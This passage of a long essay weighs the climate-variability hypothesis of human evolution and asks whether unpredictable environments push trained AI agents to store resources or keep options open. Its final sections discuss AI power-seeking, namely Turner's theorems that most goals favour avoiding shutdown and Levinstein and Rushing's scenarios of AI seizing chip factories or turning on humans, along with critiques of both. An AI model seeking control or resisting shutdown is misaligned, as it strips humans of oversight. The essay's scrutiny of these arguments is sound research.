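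This is probably the strongest local evidence for the hypothesis, because it links the instability to people's food and water. Its main weakness is that layers are missing between the two sets of tools. The core dates the change in environment, but the change in behavior can only be placed somewhere in that gap, and people might have begun making the new tools before 400,000 years ago. The unstable stage that Potts and Faith calculated from the Earth's orbit began 358,000 years ago, about 40,000 years after conditions at Olorgesailie started to fluctuate. Orbital cycles are therefore unlikely to have started the local instability, and similar upheavals in other basins could have happened at different times.

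### Lakes, other mammals and skulls

Susanne Shultz and Mark Maslin used a different record, the history of deep lakes that repeatedly filled and dried up in the East African Rift Valley. In 2013 they reported that hominin diversity was highest about 1.9 million years ago, when such lakes appeared along the whole length of the valley. A large increase in brain size and the first migrations into Asia came at about the same time. Smaller increases in brain size came later, during dry periods with few or no lakes. The lake record therefore fits variability selection about 1.9 million years ago but fits it poorly afterward.

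If climate instability breaks up habitats and so creates new species, as Potts and Faith suggest, it should have affected other animals too. In 2022, Andrew Cohen and colleagues tested this by comparing environmental records from across Africa with estimates of how fast mammal species in eastern Africa had appeared and died out, allowing for gaps in the fossil record. They found that environmental variability had increased since about 3.7 million years ago, as Potts maintained, but had no statistically significant relationship with either rate.

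Cohen and colleagues concluded that their findings were inconsistent with variability selection as an explanation of how species arise and disappear. The result does not rule out Potts's original claim, which was about traits, not numbers of species. In 1998 he explicitly separated theories of adaptation from theories of species turnover. However, the 2015 test relied on the first appearances of species. If hominin first appearances really do cluster in unstable times, something about hominins must explain why mammals in general show no such link.

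Skulls allow a more direct test because researchers can estimate both an individual's brain size and the climate where that individual lived. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) matched 166 brain-size estimates from the past million years with a climate model's estimates of temperature, rainfall and plant growth at each place and time. Large brains should be more common where conditions varied more over 10,000 years if instability favors them, or where conditions were steady if the expensive brain hypothesis holds instead.

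Larger brains were associated with steadier long-term rainfall. Brain size was also related to plant growth, but these variables explained little of the variation between skulls. Body size was much more strongly linked to climate, increasing by about 0.9% for each degree of cooling.

Before testing the real fossils, Will and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial fossil datasets for each climate variable, with effects of known size, and counted how often their method detected those effects. For brain size, it could reliably detect medium and strong effects of average conditions such as temperature and rainfall, but it had little power to detect effects of long-term variability. Finding no effect of variability would therefore have been almost uninformative. The relationship they did find is more interesting because it is the opposite of what variability selection predicts. But studies with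 low power often overestimate the size of the effects they find.

Their measure may also not capture the kind of variability Potts meant. A window of 10,000 years covers only half of a typical wet and dry cycle, so it can make a region that changes greatly over 20,000 years look fairly steady. Comparing skulls from different places also cannot show how earlier instability affected the ancestors that all these populations shared.

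### Can a swinging climate produce a lasting trend?

Brain size roughly doubled between early *Homo* and later *Homo sapiens*. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, asked which theories could explain a change that continued in one direction for so long. One study they cite found that brain size changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, then rose, paused and rose again. Another estimated that 64% to 88% of the trend happened within lineages, and that the rest came from some species replacing others.

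Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that variability selection has an advantage over many rival theories because researchers can measure climate variability from dust and oxygen isotopes, without using any evidence about hominins. Some theories about social life, by contrast, infer the size of ancient groups from the size of ancient brains, then use group size to explain brain size.

Ben-Dor and Barkai's main objection is that variability has no direction. Unstable climate stages alternated with stable ones, but brains did not grow and shrink in step. They also ask why other African mammals, which lived through the same climate, did not follow the same path. Potts answers that most species tracked their habitats or died out, and that hominins had useful starting traits such as upright walking and a varied diet. Ben-Dor and Barkai reply that these traits would then account for much of the difference.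 They also point out that an unstable climate does not supply the extra energy that a larger brain needs.

The objection about direction is partly mistaken. If large brains make hominins versatile, a climate with growing swings can push brain size steadily upward, just as the best tolerance in the earlier calculation rises with s. The oxygen record does show growing swings. But this defense relies on the worldwide rise in variability, not on the eight East African stages, and the two predict different timing. Will and colleagues describe a particularly rapid increase in brain size between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago. Only the most recent of the eight stages, from 358,000 to 50,000 years ago, overlaps this interval, and it covers about a quarter of it. Some shorter unstable stages also fall within the interval, but the long ones were supposed to matter most.

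Ben‐Dor and Barkai are promoting their own theory, that hominins reduced the supply of large prey and had to catch smaller, faster animals, which made hunting steadily harder. Their criteria suit theories like this, in which a lineage keeps making its own problem worse, and several others have the same structure. According to the social brain hypothesis, keeping track of relationships in larger groups favored larger brains, which made still larger groups possible. Cultural theories propose a similar cycle between brains and the stock of knowledge that people had to learn. Cooking, on the other hand, would explain where the energy came from but not why people used it for thinking.

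These explanations can be combined. Potts argued in 1998 that ecological and social pressures were linked, because changes in food and water alter how people compete and cooperate. This makes his position more plausible but harder to test, since a social cause and a climatic cause could produce the same skulls at the same dates.

Some of the changes may not need an adaptive explanation. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, point to extensive research on the role of neutral processes in evolution, such as random changes in the frequency of genes. They criticize a different school of thought, but their warning against adaptive stories applies to variability selection too. The hypothesis is also hard to test because human evolution happened only once. Researchers have a few related species that shared much of their history, whereas with birds they can compare hundreds of lineages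 to see whether large brains regularly follow a change of habitat. Potts recognized that tests of his hypothesis "rest heavily on correlation" and called for more precise evidence from many sites.

### What versatile people did

If Potts is right, unstable conditions favored people who could change what they ate, where they lived and how they organized themselves. At Olduvai in Tanzania, early toolmakers usually carried stone less than three kilometers, but after a series of environmental changes they used stone from farther away and worked in more parts of the landscape. Potts also thought that strong cooperation within groups helped people deal with unexpected shortages. He argued that because the ancestral environment did not pose one stable set of problems, human thinking cannot consist mainly of mechanisms specialized for particular problems. That does not strictly follow, because a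 mind with many specialized mechanisms might also cope well with change, but it shows that he meant chiefly versatility in behavior and thought.

Potts wrote that later humans had sophisticated ways of buffering uncertainty. These could include stored food, but he emphasized mobility, broad use of the land and cooperation. Stored food is heavy to carry and may spoil, so people who move often can be better off relying on other people. In 1982, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner described how Ju/'hoansi foragers in the Kalahari exchanged gifts with partners in distant camps, whom they could visit when food or water ran short at home. The obsidian at Olorgesailie might be evidence of similar ties, though the people who used it could also have collected it themselves on longer journeys.

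Ruth Blasco and colleagues reported in 2019 that the inhabitants of Qesem Cave in Israel, between 420,000 and 200,000 years ago, apparently kept deer bones for up to nine weeks before eating the marrow. Evidence of large stores appears much later. Ian Kuijt and Bill Finlayson described granaries near the Dead Sea that people built a little over 11,000 years ago, shortly before they began to grow domesticated crops. Large-scale storage could have begun earlier, since older pits and wooden buildings may not have survived.

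The timing still fits poorly with the idea that humans learned to accumulate reserves because their environment was unstable. The last of the eight unstable stages ended 50,000 years ago, but the granaries date from the present warm period, when the climate has been much steadier than in the preceding ice age. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible until the climate stabilized, partly because rapid swings would have ruined any attempt to depend on a few crops. Farming then produced harvests large enough to store and tied people to the places where they stored them. Much of that grain was for a predictable hungry season each year. Any more that people kept in case the next harvest failed was insurance, like the extra fat a bird carries in winter.

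## What training under unpredictability selects for

Researchers can put artificial agents through many generations or training runs, change one feature of the environment and compare the results. They cannot do this with human evolution, for example to see whether people would still have learned to store grain in a steadier climate. The results with artificial agents will depend on both the environment and how the process turns success into change, which differs between natural selection and reinforcement learning.

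### What selection copies and training adjusts

Natural selection changes the mix of types in a population, while reinforcement learning usually changes the mix of actions in a single agent's policy. In simple cases, the same math describes both changes. If 30% of a population always takes action A, a randomly chosen member has a 0.3 probability of taking A, the same as an agent whose policy takes A 30% of the time. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) therefore treats a population and a policy as the same list of probabilities.

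The rules for changing those probabilities can match too. Suppose an agent takes action A with probability x and action B otherwise, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Under a rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, any payoff makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did. After a payoff of u from A, the probability of A rises to x + u(1 − x). After a payoff of v from B, it falls to x − vx. The agent takes A a fraction x of the time, so the average change is

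x · u(1 − x) − (1 − x) · vx = x(1 − x)(u − v)

This is also the replicator equation, the standard formula in evolutionary game theory for how fast a type's share of a population grows when its members have fitness u and everyone else has fitness v. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that connects the two, and describes replicator dynamics as the limit of certain learning rules as their steps shrink toward zero. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) draws a similar parallel, with an action's expected return in place of fitness.

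The parallel between learning and natural selection holds for average payoffs but fails when payoffs fluctuate for a whole population at once. A learning rule called multiplicative weights keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by e^(ηu) after a payoff of u, where η is a small step size. The exponents add, so after many rounds an option's weight depends on the sum of its payoffs. Selection multiplies the number of plants by u itself, so the number of plants depends on the product of the payoffs.

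In the bet-hedging example of two annual plants, the offspring numbers over one good year and one bad year add up to 4.2 for the erratic type A and 2.5 for the steadier type B. A learner that received these numbers as payoffs would prefer type A's strategy, although selection favors type B. It would prefer type B's if its payoff each year were the logarithm of that year's offspring number.

Losses also last longer in evolution than in training, where each new episode starts with whatever the designer supplies, even if the agent lost everything in the last one. Within an episode, the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

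McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculated how much extra weight selection gives to shared dangers. If a catastrophe kills a fraction p of a gene's carriers at one stroke, it slows the gene's long-run growth as much as independent deaths would at a rate

−ln(1 − p)/p

times as high. The factor is about 1.05 when a tenth of the carriers die together, 1.5 when 60% do and 4.7 when 99% do.

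In their example, a car kills each traveler independently with probability μ, while everyone who flies on a given day shares one plane, which crashes with probability λ. If λ is a quarter of μ, the genotype that grows fastest sends three quarters of its members by plane and one quarter by car. The drivers take the greater personal risk, but they keep a plane crash from wiping out the lineage. An agent trained to maximize its own average chance of survival would always fly.

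### Ten rounds of a favorable gamble

The same contrast appears with money. Suppose an agent starts with one unit and gambles for ten rounds, staking a fixed fraction of what it has each time. With probability 0.5 it gets back five times the stake, and otherwise it loses the stake. The Kelly fraction is 0.375. The table compares it with three other fractions.

| Fraction staked | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending with less than one unit |
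|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.375 | 87 | 9.3 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 1,878 | 1 | 38% |
| 1 | 9,537 | 0 | 99.9% |

An agent that stakes everything ends with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. In the remaining case it wins ten times in a row and ends with 9,765,625 units, enough to give it the highest average by far.

If the reward is the agent's final wealth, training on expected return favors staking everything. If the reward is the logarithm of final wealth, which measures compound growth, the same training method favors staking 0.375 of the agent's wealth rather than all of it, because a single total loss would make the reward negative infinity. The designer's choice of reward therefore determines whether the agent holds anything back.

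An agent trains on only a sample of episodes, which can make it more cautious than its objective implies. If it stakes everything in 100 practice episodes, there is a 91% chance that it ends every one of them with nothing. Its observed average is then zero, and training would push it toward smaller stakes. This caution would disappear with enough episodes, or with a method that learned the value of each round separately, since the agent wins a single round half the time.

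In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) tried to make reinforcement learning account for compound growth. Their example is a bet that gains 50% on heads and loses 40% on tails. The agent's expected holdings grow by 5% per toss, but in a typical long run its actual holdings shrink by about 5% per toss.

Their method trains the agent on a weighted mixture,

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × long-run growth rate

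where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much growth matters. The algorithm cannot observe the long-run growth rate, so it estimates one from the last N rewards. It adds them up, takes the Nth root of the total and keeps the sign. They report that the resulting agents did better than conventional ones in demanding simulations.

The estimate is only loosely a geometric mean, because it takes the root of a sum instead of a product. It mainly shrinks the value of big wins. With N = 5, a total reward of 32 scores 2, while a total equally likely to be 0 or 64 scores about 1.15 on average. An agent trained on this estimate would favor steady results, as bet-hedging does, but it might get them by avoiding gambles rather than by saving resources.

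*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that the geometric mean is the right target for an investor only if the value they place on money is logarithmic. Trained agents are similar, since the mechanics of training do not force them to care about compound growth.

### Which agents leave copies

Some methods of building artificial agents copy the successful ones, as evolution does. Whether these methods produce cautious agents depends on how many agents compete and how the method selects which ones to copy.

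Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated agents that each inherited a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambled once in their lives. An agent received a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise. Every gamble therefore had an expected payoff of 1, so an agent trained on expected return would have no reason to prefer one to another. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of offspring mutated to a random new value of χ.

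In populations of 100, the average χ after 950 generations was 0.69, compared with the 0.5 expected if selection favored no particular value. Populations of 5,000 or more showed little or no preference. This matches the small-population penalty for independent risks described earlier. A gamble with χ = 0.5 has an effective disadvantage of about 1% in a population of 100 but 0.01% in one of 10,000. Large populations became cautious only when Hintze and colleagues split them into small groups. With 128 groups of 128 agents, caution evolved even when many agents moved between groups in each generation.

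The effect also faded when each gamble mattered less. If agents also received a guaranteed payoff, or played the gamble many times and added up the results, the average χ moved back toward 0.5. Populations of 50 still evolved some caution with ten gambles per life. Since reinforcement learning typically averages over far more than ten episodes, most trained agents probably can't become cautious this way.

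Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, compared ways of choosing parents. Cautious agents always received a payoff of 10, and bold ones received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the cautious type took over the population in 53% to 56% of runs. Unlike Hintze and colleagues, they found that this small advantage was about the same in populations of 10 and 1,000. It was undetectable once agents made ten decisions per lifetime.

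The result was much more lopsided when only the top scorers reproduced. When the best 10% became parents, nearly all of them were bold agents that had received 15. When the best 75% did, every cautious agent reproduced, which favored the cautious type. The payoffs mattered too. When bold agents usually received 8.33 and occasionally 25, again averaging 10, selecting the best 20% favored the cautious type because too few bold agents had received 25 to fill the places.

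This matters for AI because developers often keep the best of many variants. Suppose a developer gives the ten-round gamble to 1,000 agents that stake everything each round and 1,000 that stake 0.375 of what they have, then keeps whichever agent ends up richest. The richest possible cautious agent has about 9,537 units, while any all-in agent that survives has 9.8 million. There is a 62% chance that at least one all-in agent survives, and the developer then keeps an all-in agent. Testing each variant many times and comparing totals would not fix this, because the all-in agents also have the highest average, so the developer would have to compare typical results.

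Selection can also favor apparent boldness for reasons unrelated to variance. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two random gambles but sometimes picked the one they valued less. In each of 10,000 simulated environments, 1,000 strategies competed, and most winners were risk-seeking, meaning they exaggerated the value of large rewards. Wu and Pulcu think these strategies won because they tracked the difference between the two options more precisely and so made fewer poor choices. When only 15 strategies competed, the one that valued gambles accurately won as long as its choices were fairly consistent.

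Copying can also preserve a mixture. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2023) model a population whose members can either have one offspring for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 4 or 0.25 offspring, where everyone who gambles gets the same outcome. As with Cohen's seeds, a mixture does best. If half the members gamble, the population grows by 25% per generation in the long run. Heller and Nehama show that individuals with different degrees of risk aversion can produce the best mixture without any of them choosing at random.

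A single agent trained on the average number of offspring would always gamble, since the average is 2.125. If a company ran a thousand identical copies of it, they would win or lose together.

### Reserves that pay on average

An agent trained on expected return can still learn to save. Winter fat raises a bird's average success, and reserves can likewise raise an artificial agent's average return if running out of a resource cuts off its later rewards.

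Suppose an agent can earn one point in each of 100 rounds. Working a round takes one unit of fuel. A delivery arrives at random in 90% of rounds and brings enough fuel to work that round and refill the agent's store. If no delivery comes, the agent burns a stored unit if it has one. Each unit of storage slows the agent down, which lowers its score by a tenth of a point in every round it works. The table gives the expected total score under two rules, one where an agent without fuel misses the round and then continues, and one where the episode ends.

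| Units stored | Running out costs one round | Running out ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 89.1 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 69.7 |

The agent should store nothing if an empty tank makes it miss only one round, and two units if an empty tank ends the episode. Both columns show average total reward, with no preference for steady growth. When an empty tank ends the episode, an agent without a store can expect to work for only nine rounds out of a possible 100, and the risk of losing all the later points makes storage worthwhile.

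Unpredictability accounts for one of the two units. If deliveries failed exactly every tenth round, they would be just as reliable on average, but one unit would always be enough. An agent that counted rounds would do even better, scoring about 99, by carrying the unit only when a failure was due.

If the episode lasted only five rounds, the best store would be one unit, because less future reward would be at stake. A low discount factor has a similar effect. Even with 100 rounds, storing a third unit is not worthwhile, because three failures in a row are rare.

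Designers decide whether running out of resources is fatal to an agent, and they may have good reasons to make it survivable. In one of the evolution experiments described below, agents could continue at any energy level, because earlier work had found that agents that used less energy lived longer and so had more time to score. This made the comparison fairer but removed the main reason to hold a reserve.

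### Learning in changing conditions

Several experiments have examined whether changing conditions produce agents that can adapt. Baxter (2025), in *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, describes one he first published in 1992. He evolved very small networks whose genes specified which connections existed, which could change and by what rule. The networks had to learn four simple input-output functions from examples.

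At first, Baxter always presented the functions and examples in the same order. The networks that evolved could learn under those conditions but failed when he changed them slightly. He then tested each network several times per generation, randomizing the order of the functions, the order of the examples and the length of training. It took at least five tests per generation to consistently produce networks with a general ability to learn. In four of five runs, the best network eventually learned perfectly in all 7,680 possible conditions.

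Baxter considered why the networks did not adapt to five particular conditions. Their offspring would face a new set, so such adaptations were useless a generation later. Learning under any conditions was also about as easy for these networks as learning under five. This fits David Stephens's account of when learning is beneficial, since the conditions changed between tests but the functions stayed the same while a network was learning them.

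Roboticists later put randomized training to practical use. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a network in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robotic hand, varying features such as the cube's size and the friction between surfaces. The network had a memory, and it adjusted to the particular hand it was controlling even though its parameters were fixed after training. In 2023, DeepMind reported that agents trained on a huge range of simulated three-dimensional tasks could work out unfamiliar ones within minutes, about as quickly as people. In both cases, the hidden details varied between episodes but stayed fixed long enough to be worth learning.

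Evolution can also tune how an agent learns. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) simulated 1,000 agents that learned by trial and error which of two options paid off more often. Each agent inherited numbers that set how strongly it reacted to good and bad results and whether it tended to repeat earlier choices. In each generation, the worst 5% left no descendants and the best 5% left two each.

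When agents had only 5 trials with each pair of options instead of 20, they evolved to learn faster. They also evolved a tendency to alternate between the options, while agents with 80 trials per pair evolved a tendency to repeat earlier choices. These tendencies varied more from run to run. Short-lived opportunities thus favored sampling alternatives, which is a limited way of keeping options open that did not involve collecting anything.

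### Bigger networks did not come from changing worlds

If unpredictable conditions reward versatility, they might produce larger neural networks, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts for brains. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) tested this in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, using agents that foraged on a grid containing edible and poisonous items. Color indicated which items were edible, and the meaning of the colors changed with the season. Each 100-step episode had one to four seasons.

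Every agent inherited a network and trained it by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes. The best 10% of each generation passed on mutated copies of their starting networks, without what they had learned. In each environment, 20 populations of 150 agents evolved for 400 generations. In one version every step used the same amount of energy, and in the other larger networks used more.

When larger networks used no extra energy, networks grew in all the environments, and the number of seasons made no significant difference. When larger networks used more energy, networks tended to be smaller in environments with more seasons (a correlation of −0.43), and those from the four-season environment were significantly smaller than those from environments with one or two seasons. Agents collected less food when there were more seasons, which left less energy to support a large network. This is consistent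 with the expensive brain hypothesis.

But the experiment tested predictable change. The seasons always came in the same order and lasted equally long, so agents could learn the pattern during their 1,000 practice episodes.

In their 2026 sequel, Heesom-Green and colleagues added unpredictable change by giving the foods new colors each season. An agent had to find out what was edible by eating it, and the connections in its network changed as it did so. Some populations had four seasons from the start. Others began with one and moved to four, either suddenly or by adding one season every 100 generations. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, for 1,100 generations each time.

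| Seasons | Network size after a static start | Food collected after a static start |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Larger if the change was sudden, no different if gradual | No different |
| Unpredictable | Larger | More |

In each case, populations that moved from static to changing conditions were compared with populations that had four seasons throughout. Their networks shrank after the move but stayed larger than those of the comparison populations. When changes were unpredictable, the populations with larger networks also collected more food. This resembles the finding that large-brained birds moved into variable habitats more readily than variable habitats produced large brains.

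Size may not explain the better foraging, however. A population that began with one season also had an easier task at first, and might have evolved better ways of finding food before it had to cope with changing colors. Separating the two explanations would require populations with the same easy start but a limit on network size. The static phase did little to enlarge networks and seems mostly to have kept them from shrinking. The correlation between generation and size was only 0.037 during that phase, whereas size tended to fall in the changing environments.

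### Do unpredictable conditions make agents gather more?

These experiments provide little evidence about hoarding. The agents scored by eating, so they benefited from eating as much as they could however the seasons changed, and they had no separate store to fill. In the 2025 experiment, agents got less food when changes were more frequent, because the changes made foraging harder.

One search of recent preprints found no experiment that varied unpredictability and measured how much agents gathered, though it could easily have missed one. Some studies come close. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) includes tests in which the signal that shows agents where resources are is missing half the time, which makes the agents' information unreliable but not the supply itself.

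In *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (2024), an agent can die if it manages its food badly. When it could learn and plan three steps ahead, it survived a ten-step run in a changing environment without ever becoming completely hungry or running out of food. This was one illustrative run, and it shows prudent use of a food supply more than stockpiling.

Inventory management is a more promising place to look because the agent's whole task is deciding how much stock to hold. *A Simulation Environment and Reinforcement Learning Method for Waste Reduction* (2022) trained agents to order stock, with sales minus waste as the reward, and compared their performance at different levels of randomness in demand. Another test weighted waste ten times as heavily.

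A simplified example of a shop shows what training should produce in such a task. Suppose the shop throws away unsold items at the end of each day, and each wasted item costs w times as much as a sale earns. The best order is then the amount that exceeds demand on a fraction 1/(1 + w) of days. The table gives that amount for fairly predictable and very unpredictable demand, each averaging 100 items a day.

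| Cost of a wasted item | Demand between 90 and 110 | Demand between 50 and 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108 | 141 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 92 | 59 |

The calculation assumes every level of demand within the range is equally likely. When demand becomes less predictable, the agent holds more if waste costs less than a lost sale, the same amount if the two cost the same, and much less if waste costs much more. So a trained agent that held a large stock would be responding to the cost of waste as much as to the uncertainty.

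A direct test would keep the average supply of a resource constant and vary only how well agents could predict the supply. Agents would be able to store the resource at a known penalty, and in some versions the episode would end when an agent ran out. Researchers could then move the trained agents to a steady supply and see whether they still stored as much.

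## Whether unpredictability is a reason to gather resources and keep options

A trained agent might keep reserves out of habit, but a capable one could also work out whether reserves are worthwhile. An unpredictable world might then lead agents to gather resources or keep their options open because doing so is sensible whatever their goals are.

### When waiting is worth paying for

Option value is economists' term for the gain from being able to choose later, after learning more. Suppose an agent can start one of two projects, and the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In one state the first project pays 1 + d and the second pays 1 − d. In the other state the payoffs are reversed. An agent that commits now gets 1 on average, whichever project it picks. It can also keep both projects open for a while, at a cost of k.

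If the agent learns the state before it has to choose, it picks the right project and gets 1 + d − k, so waiting is better than committing whenever d is greater than k. If it learns nothing, it has to guess anyway, so waiting is worth 1 − k and is always worse than committing.

Between these extremes, the agent might get a signal that is right with probability q. Waiting is then worth

1 + (2q − 1)d − k

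The table gives this value for d = 0.5 and k = 0.1.

| What the agent learns before choosing | Value of waiting | Value of committing now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 1 |
| A signal that is right 60% of the time | 1.0 | 1 |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time | 1.2 | 1 |
| The state itself | 1.4 | 1 |

The information has to stay true until the project yields its return. Suppose the agent learns the state exactly, but there is a 40% chance that the world will switch to the other state before then. Its information will be right only 60% of the time, and waiting gains nothing. An agent therefore has no reason to wait if the environment changes too fast.

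How much the agent knows at the start also matters. If it is already 90% sure of the state, committing now is worth 1.4, the same as giving up some payoff to find out for certain. Being less sure now makes waiting more attractive only if the agent will know more later.

If no signal shows the state, as in the unpredictable environments that organisms face, holding the projects open has no option value. A lineage can hedge by putting half its effort into each project, which yields 1 in either state. Because its results multiply across generations, hedging does better than committing to one project, which has a geometric mean of √(1.5 × 0.5) = 0.87. An agent that maximizes its average payoff gains nothing by splitting its effort, since it averages 1 either way.

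Reserves are a special case because they do not require a forecast. A bird cannot foresee how long a famine will last, but it can burn its fat when it gets hungry. Taxi money helps the traveler who finds out that the bus has broken down while there is still time to call a taxi, but not one who learns only at the airport that the plane left early. So unpredictability is a reason to hold a reserve when the agent will discover the surprise in time for the reserve to help.

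### Being prepared and being in control

Carrying taxi money protects a traveler against surprises but gives them no control over anyone else. Levinstein and Rushing base their argument on this difference. "Goal robust power" is being in a position to reach a goal even if circumstances change, and "resource control power" is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. They expect AI systems with distant goals to seek the first kind, but they do not think it follows that these systems would seek the second, which is the main reason people worry about AI.

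Robust plans are useful when the future is hard to predict. Early in a chess game, a player cannot foresee the opponent's moves far ahead, so it makes sense to control the center of the board, which helps against almost any reply. Near the end, when few replies are possible, the player can aim directly at checkmate. Similarly, someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home does not need a robust plan.

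Whether a plan is robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She needs some money, and would cross the street for ten million dollars, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Similarly, an AI system whose goal was to calculate π might seize chip factories, or it might conclude that a healthy economy, which keeps making and improving chips, is a safer source of computing power. It might also want people around to trade with, especially if it had no body.

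They also describe circumstances in which control would follow. An AI system might turn on people if it saw them as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. They give a 25% probability that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but call this a personal estimate and do not derive it from a calculation.

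Most reserves that biologists have studied fall on the harmless side of this distinction. A starling's extra 3% of body weight does not stop other starlings from eating. The Ju/'hoansi foragers who visited distant partners in hard times depended on those partners doing well. But dominant willow tits, which can push others away from food, carry less fat than subordinate ones. An agent strong enough to take what it needs may therefore have little reason to save. Whether an agent prepares for surprises by storing or by dominating others depends partly on which is easier, and a more capable AI system might find domination easier.

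One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### Counting the goals that favor more options

Turner and colleagues' theorems give a more general reason to expect agents to keep their options open. Turner explains the idea with a small example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Markov decision processes (MDPs) are the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. In the example, an agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays with its choice forever. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1.

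If the agent cares only about its next reward, it is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting. If it cares a lot about the future, its choice depends on where it ends up. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting. So waiting is best for two thirds of possible goals.

The general version covers any assignment of rewards to states and all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. If, after relabeling the states, one action leads to everything that another does and more, at least as many shuffles favor the first action as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles favor avoiding it.

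The theorem would hold in a perfectly predictable world, so it cannot show that less predictability makes agents seek more options. In the example, the agent knows what every choice leads to and how much it likes each result. If it wants chocolate, it waits because waiting leads to chocolate. Only an observer who doesn't know what it wants would think it was keeping its options open.

The theorems also don't imply that agents keep gathering options forever. Turner points out that people save money to spend it, and that an agent usually gives up options eventually to get what it wants. In one of his examples, the distribution of rewards gives a path with no later choices about a 91% chance of being best. In a note added in 2023, he called the post correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

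Thorstad objects to the counting of states itself. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. If real agents behaved this way, we could easily make them harmless. But if a capable agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

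A defender could reply that states in the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, while states in Dreamland do not. This is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption. Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent itself. A person who would help an old woman across the street might prefer to rob her if their values were reversed. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that does not make the person likely to have harmful values.

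Organisms illustrate this well. Selection has shaped their behavior, so the goals it serves are not a random sample of possible goals. A seed that germinates also gives up its other options permanently.

### Options that no one can rank

Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events toward a final outcome. The agent has random goals and maximizes its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. At each point it can choose among sets of odds for the final outcomes.

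Suppose one option lets an agent get any odds of outcomes that a second option offers, and some others too. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the first option. If the first option offers better odds than the second whatever the agent wants, the agent will almost certainly choose it. It will also accept some loss or risk to get it.

This supports the familiar claim that survival gives an agent at least as many options as death, since a surviving agent can usually do nothing and bring about whatever would have happened without it. It also supports the claim that free information never reduces an agent's options, since the agent can always ignore it. This is why a useless signal does no harm in the example of the two projects unless the agent has to give something up to get it.

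Real options seldom fit this pattern, because each has its own advantages. A fat bird can survive a longer famine, while a lean one is better at escaping hawks, so neither has all the other's options. Tarsney acknowledges that nearly all real choices involve such trade-offs. He thinks money, energy and computing power come closer to being useful for every goal, but treats this as an idealization.

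He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent, where an outcome is worth 1 if the agent likes it and 0 if it doesn't.

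| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes and dislikes one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best one. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot predict which option most agents will choose.

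Animals show both kinds of preference. A small bird on a winter night is like the first agent, because almost any outcome short of starving is fine. An animal that cannot breed without one large success is like the second. The same uncertainty can therefore lead one agent to build up a reserve and another to risk everything.

### How far an agent would go

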